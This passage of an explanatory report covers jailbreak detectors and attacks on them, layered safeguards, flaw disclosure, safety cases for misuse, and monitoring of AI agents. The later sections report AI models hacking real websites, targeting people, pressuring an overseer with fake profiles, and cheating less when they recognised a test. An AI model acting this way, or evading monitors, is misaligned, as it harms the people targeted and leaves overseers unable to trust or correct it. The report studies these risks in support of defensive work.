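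The new detector caught all 164 prompts that had been made to beat JBShield, at a setting where it also flagged 7 of 100 harmless prompts. With false alarms limited to 1% across ordinary harmless and harmful prompts, it caught 81%. Derya and Sunar then attacked their own defence with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. To get past the new detector, an attacker has to stop the model from refusing while keeping its activations typical of a harmless prompt, and these aims conflict.

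The new detector did less well on old attacks. Of nine standard kinds of jailbreak, it detected five better than JBShield did, one equally well and three worse. For one of those three, it detected 72% of attacks, compared with JBShield's 97%. JBShield had the advantage of 30 training examples of each kind, but replacing it with the new detector would still have made a system more vulnerable to some old attacks.

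The new defence was tested on only one small model, and its designers carried out the attacks themselves. JBShield had also looked unbreakable before outsiders broke it.

### What a second layer adds

A developer could run both detectors together. This approach, called defence in depth, uses several safeguards so that one can catch attacks that another misses. It helps less if the safeguards miss the same attacks.

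Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests. Out of 10,000, the first lets 500 through. If the filters' errors are independent, the second misses 5% of those 500, so 25 get past both, or 0.25% of the total. If the second filter misses exactly the same requests as the first, all 500 get past both and the rate is still 5%. For anything in between,

share missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p),

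where p is the miss rate of each filter and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With p = 0.05, even a moderate correlation of 0.3 gives about 1.7%, nearly seven times the figure for independent filters. The false alarms add up as well. If each filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests and either can block alone, together they block between 1% and 2%.

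Derya and Sunar's results allow a rough estimate of how often both detectors would miss the same attack. Averaged over the nine standard attacks, JBShield missed 5% and the new detector 9.6%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.05 × 0.096, or about 0.5%. But both did worst on the same kind of attack, in which a language model writes fluent, natural prompts. JBShield missed 23% of these and the new detector 42%. Multiplying the two miss rates for each kind of attack and then averaging gives 1.2%. If the detectors' misses overlap as much as possible within each kind, the figure is 3.6%. Both detectors read the activations of the same model, so a shared weakness isn't surprising.

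Safeguards that use different evidence seem less likely to miss the same attacks. Piet and colleagues built a second monitor that judges a prompt by its effect on the model rather than its appearance. It extracts the suspected jailbreak, combines it with other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them. When each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, this monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and the retrained detector missed 0.2%, but the monitor caught some new kinds of attack that the retrained detector missed. When Anthropic replayed attacks from its bug bounty, adding an output classifier stopped about three-quarters of those that had got past the input classifier.

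The truth is therefore between the two extremes, and closer to independence when the layers examine different things. All these figures are averages over fixed sets of attacks, so they overstate the protection against an adaptive attacker, who looks for requests that every layer misses.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

Layering is also FAR.AI's main advice to developers whose models did badly in its July 2026 tests. The *AI Security Leaderboard* report sets out a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires developers to ensure that no known or easily discovered version of a listed set of jailbreaks can reliably get practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The list consists of the 67 building blocks used in the tests, which can be combined in over 100 million ways.

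FAR.AI recommends separate filters on requests and answers, probes on the model's activations, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. It also suggests monitoring the model's written reasoning, which may reveal that the model is complying even when the answer is encoded.

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short of the standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that this was avoidable, because every weakness the testers found belonged to a known class of attack, and other developers already used defences against them. The repair still isn't quick, since the leaderboard report attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025.

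GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the July tests. But by 3 August someone had found a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks, according to an essay by Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS.

FAR.AI responsibly gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix the problems. However, a company could score better next time by patching only those particular combinations. FAR.AI plans to revise the list and eventually add attacks that adapt to the model's answers.

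### How reports reach developers

Developers can repair only the failures they know about, and outsiders find many of them. Testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks its terms of use, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a violation. A 2024 paper summarised by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI examined seven leading developers and found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. Some companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws.

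*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes that developers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. It also sets out a standard report that includes the system tested, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates and how often it occurs. Because a flaw in one model often exists in others, the paper proposes a central body to pass each report to every company affected.

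Companies still varied widely in how they handled jailbreak reports in August 2026. Gleave and Barton-Cooper found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting vulnerabilities. Google offered feedback buttons in its products, but with no way to describe a jailbreak method and no promise of a reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

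Google argues that a disclosure programme is unsuitable for jailbreaks because they need long-term work by people from several disciplines. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that developers can block a whole class of attacks from a few examples. Experiments support this claim, and Sangfor does this in about a day. Google is right that new classes will keep appearing, but a developer that expects them has more reason to want reports.

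OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks related to weapons. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them to discuss a jailbreak without its consent, even after it has fixed the problem. Secrecy is easy to defend before the fix, because anyone could use a published jailbreak, but afterward it mostly protects the company's reputation. The agreements also don't make clear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

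Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, already encouraged good-faith research into vulnerabilities in its systems. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a separate HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding at a time agreed with Anthropic. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want the same terms for weapons-related jailbreaks. They also point out that the cyber programme pays nothing, even though Anthropic has warned that researchers without a well-paid way to report jailbreaks may sell them to criminals.

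They would eventually hand the whole process to an independent clearinghouse, which would grade each report, notify all the affected developers and governments at once, and let the researcher publish after a fixed period. Software security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that center. Developers don't have to respond to these reports, and some may prefer not to, because a written record that a company knew about a danger could help people who later sue it.

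## What a passed test does and does not show

A developer whose red team can no longer break a model still has to decide whether to release it. That decision depends on how millions of people will use the model, but the developer has only a limited number of tests as evidence.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose the library asks its chatbot 3,000 questions drawn at random from readers' messages, and the chatbot never gives away an ending. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is

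(1 − p)^3,000.

The probability of seeing no failures is 5% when the true failure rate, p, is about 0.1%, and less for any higher p. The staff can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. FAR.AI used the same reasoning to get its $14,200 figure from 1,000 failed attacks.

A limit of 0.1% may not be low enough. If readers ask a million questions a day, it allows 1,000 spoilers a day. Lowering the limit to one in ten million would take 30 million clean trials. The limit also holds only if the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses a quarter of them, 3,000 clean trials show only that the rate is below about 0.13%.

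The bigger problem is that an attacker doesn't choose questions at random. Suppose one question in 100,000 uses a wording that gets the chatbot to name the murderer. A random test of 3,000 questions has a 97% chance of missing that wording. A reader who finds it can use it every time and post it online. The test result was correct for ordinary readers, but it didn't measure the risk from a reader who searches for such a wording. To assess the risk from attackers, a developer has to estimate how much work a jailbreak takes and who would do it.

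### From effort to expected harm

Developers can set out such estimates in a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't give dangerous help even without safeguards. Once a model can give such help, the developer has to argue that the safeguards keep the risk low enough.

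The AI Security Institute's principles divide this work into five steps. In the first two, the developer states what the safeguards must prevent and describes the safeguards. The next two cover the evaluation, and the last combines the evidence into an argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) follows these steps for an imaginary developer. The attacker in this example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

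1. Experts write the requests that such a project would require. Red-teamers try to get the guarded model to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each tester gets for the time spent.
2. The developer adds the time that attackers would lose to account bans. It measures this separately, because constantly banning the red team would leave it less time to look for jailbreaks.
3. Experts estimate how many novices try each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time, both with no AI assistant and with an unguarded one.
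4. The developer calculates the expected harm with the guarded model and subtracts the harm expected with no model at all.

In slightly simplified notation, the expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards reduce p(t) by slowing the attacker down. If a stage of the project takes time w with an unguarded model and getting past the safeguards adds time e, then

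p_guarded(w + e) = p_unguarded(w).

Suppose ten novices try each year. Nine give up after three months and one after twelve. Each month of work with the guarded model requires another two months of jailbreaking, so a novice gets as much done in three months with it as in one month with the unguarded model, and as much in twelve months as in four. The percentages below are invented.

| Assistant | Chance of success after 3 months | After 12 months | Expected successes per year |
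|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1% | 0.019 |
| Unguarded | 2% | 10% | 0.280 |
| Guarded | 0.2% | 3% | 0.048 |

The unguarded model adds 0.261 successes a year, or about one every four years. The guarded model adds 0.029, or about one every 34 years. If each success does $1 billion of damage, the guarded model adds $29 million of expected harm a year. The developer compares this figure with a limit it set in advance.

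A red team can measure only the extra time, e. The other numbers come largely from experts' judgement. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the result, but there is little evidence on how many attempts occur. McPhillips reported for CNN that Anthropic had found about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning biological activity in 30 days of use. Some of these may be legitimate research, so the figure isn't a count of people trying to make weapons.

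Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They suggest choosing pessimistic values, but warn that too much pessimism would lead developers to raise false alarms, burdening them for little benefit. The method is still useful because critics can see exactly which number to dispute.

### How long the result lasts

If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the extra time falls almost to zero and the guarded model becomes about as dangerous as the unguarded one. In the example, the red team therefore keeps working after release. It searches the internet for jailbreaks and can buy them on black markets, as a novice might. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

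Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. The risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices need time to carry out a project, so responding within a month was fast enough. That result depends on the settings they chose, and a month would be far too slow for a harm that takes a few days. They leave such cases as an open problem.

The safety case also depends on claims that the calculation doesn't test. The model must not offer another route to the same kind of harm, the safeguards must stay switched on, and the model must behave in tests as it does in real use.

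### Anthropic's case in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through its argument section by section in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic argues that a catastrophe from a new kind of weapon requires three unlikely events. A well-resourced group has to try to make the weapon, which Anthropic estimates at 1–10% for each group. The attempt has to succeed (1–10%), and someone has to release the weapon on purpose or by accident (5–20% per decade).

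Multiplying the highest figures gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 500 for each group, and multiplying the lowest gives 1 in 200,000. Anthropic's overall range is about 1 in 50 to 1 in 20,000 per decade, which is what ten such groups would produce.

Mowshowitz thinks the upper figure is too low for such an uncertain subject. He expects large states to try more often if they believe they can succeed, and he points out that the chance of success depends on how much the AI helps. He agrees with Anthropic that long use of a model probably adds more risk than a single exchange, but he thinks a single exchange could still help a great deal, because one good answer could solve a problem that a group is stuck on. If he is right, a safeguard that makes a long series of answers slow to obtain gives less protection than the calculation implies.

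Anthropic's upper figure of 0.2% a year still implies substantial expected harm, because Anthropic thinks the event could be at least ten times as damaging as COVID-19. The company estimates that a 1% yearly chance of another COVID-19 implies hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and a 0.2% chance of something ten times worse implies twice that. Anthropic rates the biological risk as low but not negligible.

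The report also describes a failure that jailbreak tests could not have caught. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on some contractors' conversations with the models. The system had marked this traffic as internal. Mowshowitz puts the number of people involved at about 50,000. Most of them were presumably doing ordinary paid work, so the direct harm was probably small. But a safety case depends on the safeguards being on, and for eleven months Anthropic wrongly believed they were on for these contractors. It has since raised a February rating from "very low" to "low".

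Mowshowitz also notes that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. This is a problem for the safety case, which needs red-teamers at least as good as the attackers. If one outside team finds many jailbreaks that the others miss, another skilled team might find still more.

Outside reviewers can check both the safeguards and such arguments. The research group METR reviewed the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February report. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. A trust that oversees Anthropic could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the company published it.

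### The demand to block every jailbreak

In June 2026, while Claude Fable 5 was suspended, the White House reportedly told Anthropic to make the model impossible to jailbreak before offering it again. In *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, Park (2026) summarised Wired's report of the demand and security experts' response that no current technology could meet it. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, not from a list of forbidden topics that a developer can lock away, and unusual prompts can influence it in ways nobody has tried. Anthropic had already said that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

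The demand for "no jailbreaks" has some merit. If one successful attack could kill a great many people, blocking 99% of attempts is not very reassuring. The demand is also easier to state than an estimate of expected harm and makes it harder for a developer to dismiss its own failures as minor.

No test can show that a developer has complied with a rule that allows no harmful output, because however many attacks fail, the chance that another succeeds could still be above zero. The surest ways to comply are to keep the model from the public or to make sure it has no dangerous knowledge or skills. Removing biology papers from the training data might partly achieve the second. This would be much harder in cybersecurity, where a model that can find and fix flaws in a program can also find where to attack it. A government that finds any chance of misuse unacceptable would do better to prohibit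 the release explicitly.

Such a rule would also have to cover Anthropic's competitors, whose models people have jailbroken too. Park warns that it could stop releases indefinitely or push companies to demonstrate safety only on paper. The government eventually lifted its controls after a repair aimed at the one reported technique, which is far less than blocking every jailbreak. Officials could instead have set a maximum for expected harm and a deadline for repairing serious failures. A developer can provide evidence on both, and outsiders can challenge that evidence.

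### Practice for a model's own misconduct

Redwood Research meant its injury task as practice for handling models that cause harm without an attacker. Ziegler told Filan that the project's two tests loosely matched two strategies a deceptive model could use. The contractors' attacks matched the strategy of waiting to misbehave until there is a clear sign of real use, and the ordinary stories matched the strategy of misbehaving at random and very rarely.

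Filan suggested that a model could also steer events towards a situation nobody has tested and misbehave only there. Ziegler answered that the steering would itself be unacceptable, and that whoever supervises the model should detect it. His answer moves much of the problem from adversarial training to supervision, but a person checking one sentence for injuries gets little practice at spotting a long plan.

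The case that methods carry over is stronger than the case that results do. Anthropic now monitors its own AI agents with a system much like the cascades it uses against jailbreaks. According to Mowshowitz, one Claude model reads what the agents have done and flags possible sabotage or deception. A second stage removes false alarms, and people review about 50 cases a week. The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems the first stage had caught. A METR staff member attacked the system and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Filtering, red-teaming and the tradeoff between misses and false alarms all carry over to monitoring agents.

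The main objection is that a model can fail on its own, without a jailbreak. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). In August, the AI Security Institute reported that agents running on Claude Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations in a cybersecurity test. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

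In these cases the testers had given the models a task, and the harm came from how the models carried it out. A safeguard that checks only for forbidden requests would not have caught it. One that checks a model's actions might have helped, for instance by holding back any code an agent tries to publish.

Such failures can also be too rare for ordinary testing to catch. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents. If each incident was a single run, a random check of 3,000 runs would have had only a 6% chance of including one. Anthropic found the incidents when it reviewed its records in July, after OpenAI's disclosure. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months.

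### Models that notice a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only then. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has dangerous aims. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one that doesn't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%.

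If a dangerous model recognises the test and passes 95% of the time, as a safe model does, then a pass leaves the chance that the model is dangerous unchanged at 10%.

An experiment in the August report shows that this can happen. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat for higher scores on its tasks. The model then cheated on coding problems that had no honest solution. It cheated significantly less when the instructions presented the same problems as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that passing the test meant not cheating. The label made no significant difference to the version from before this training. So a test could have made the cheating model look much better than it was. Because Anthropic had trained the model to cheat and the instructions openly described the test, the result doesn't show how often ordinary models do this unprompted.

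A model can also become more harmful when it mistakes a real situation for a simulation. In one of the incidents Anthropic found in July, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, according to Anthropic's account, which Casar's office quotes in a follow-up letter.

Anthropic argues that awareness of tests only partly undermines its assessments, but it lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Mowshowitz replies that the average matters less than the dangerous case, since a model with dangerous aims has the most reason to behave differently when it suspects a test. The example above supports him. Anthropic also argues that its models are poor at hiding what they are doing, but the evidence comes largely from tests too, and a model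 that was good at hiding might have produced the same results. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported.

Tests against human misuse are less exposed to this problem. To spoil one, a model would have to resist jailbreaks from the red team but comply with the same jailbreaks from criminals. Clymer and colleagues consider this implausible because the model would need a hidden goal that it could advance by helping novices do harm. They also judged in 2025 that models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. The first reason still seems sound, but the second needs rechecking for each new model.

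Testers checking for a model's own misconduct can read its written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. This works only if the reasoning is candid, and letting the reasoning affect rewards during training can teach a model to write what looks good to a grader. Anthropic found that it had accidentally done this in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It believes this made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

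A developer can also monitor the model during real work, when any signs that it has been deployed are real. Before using its unreleased Model 2 widely inside the company, Anthropic ran a limited trial in settings with better controls. But the monitoring has gaps, and Anthropic concedes that a model that knew enough about its situation could predict some of them. When the company asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, they did not name these gaps. That is mildly reassuring, but a model that meant to use the gaps would have had good reason not to mention them.
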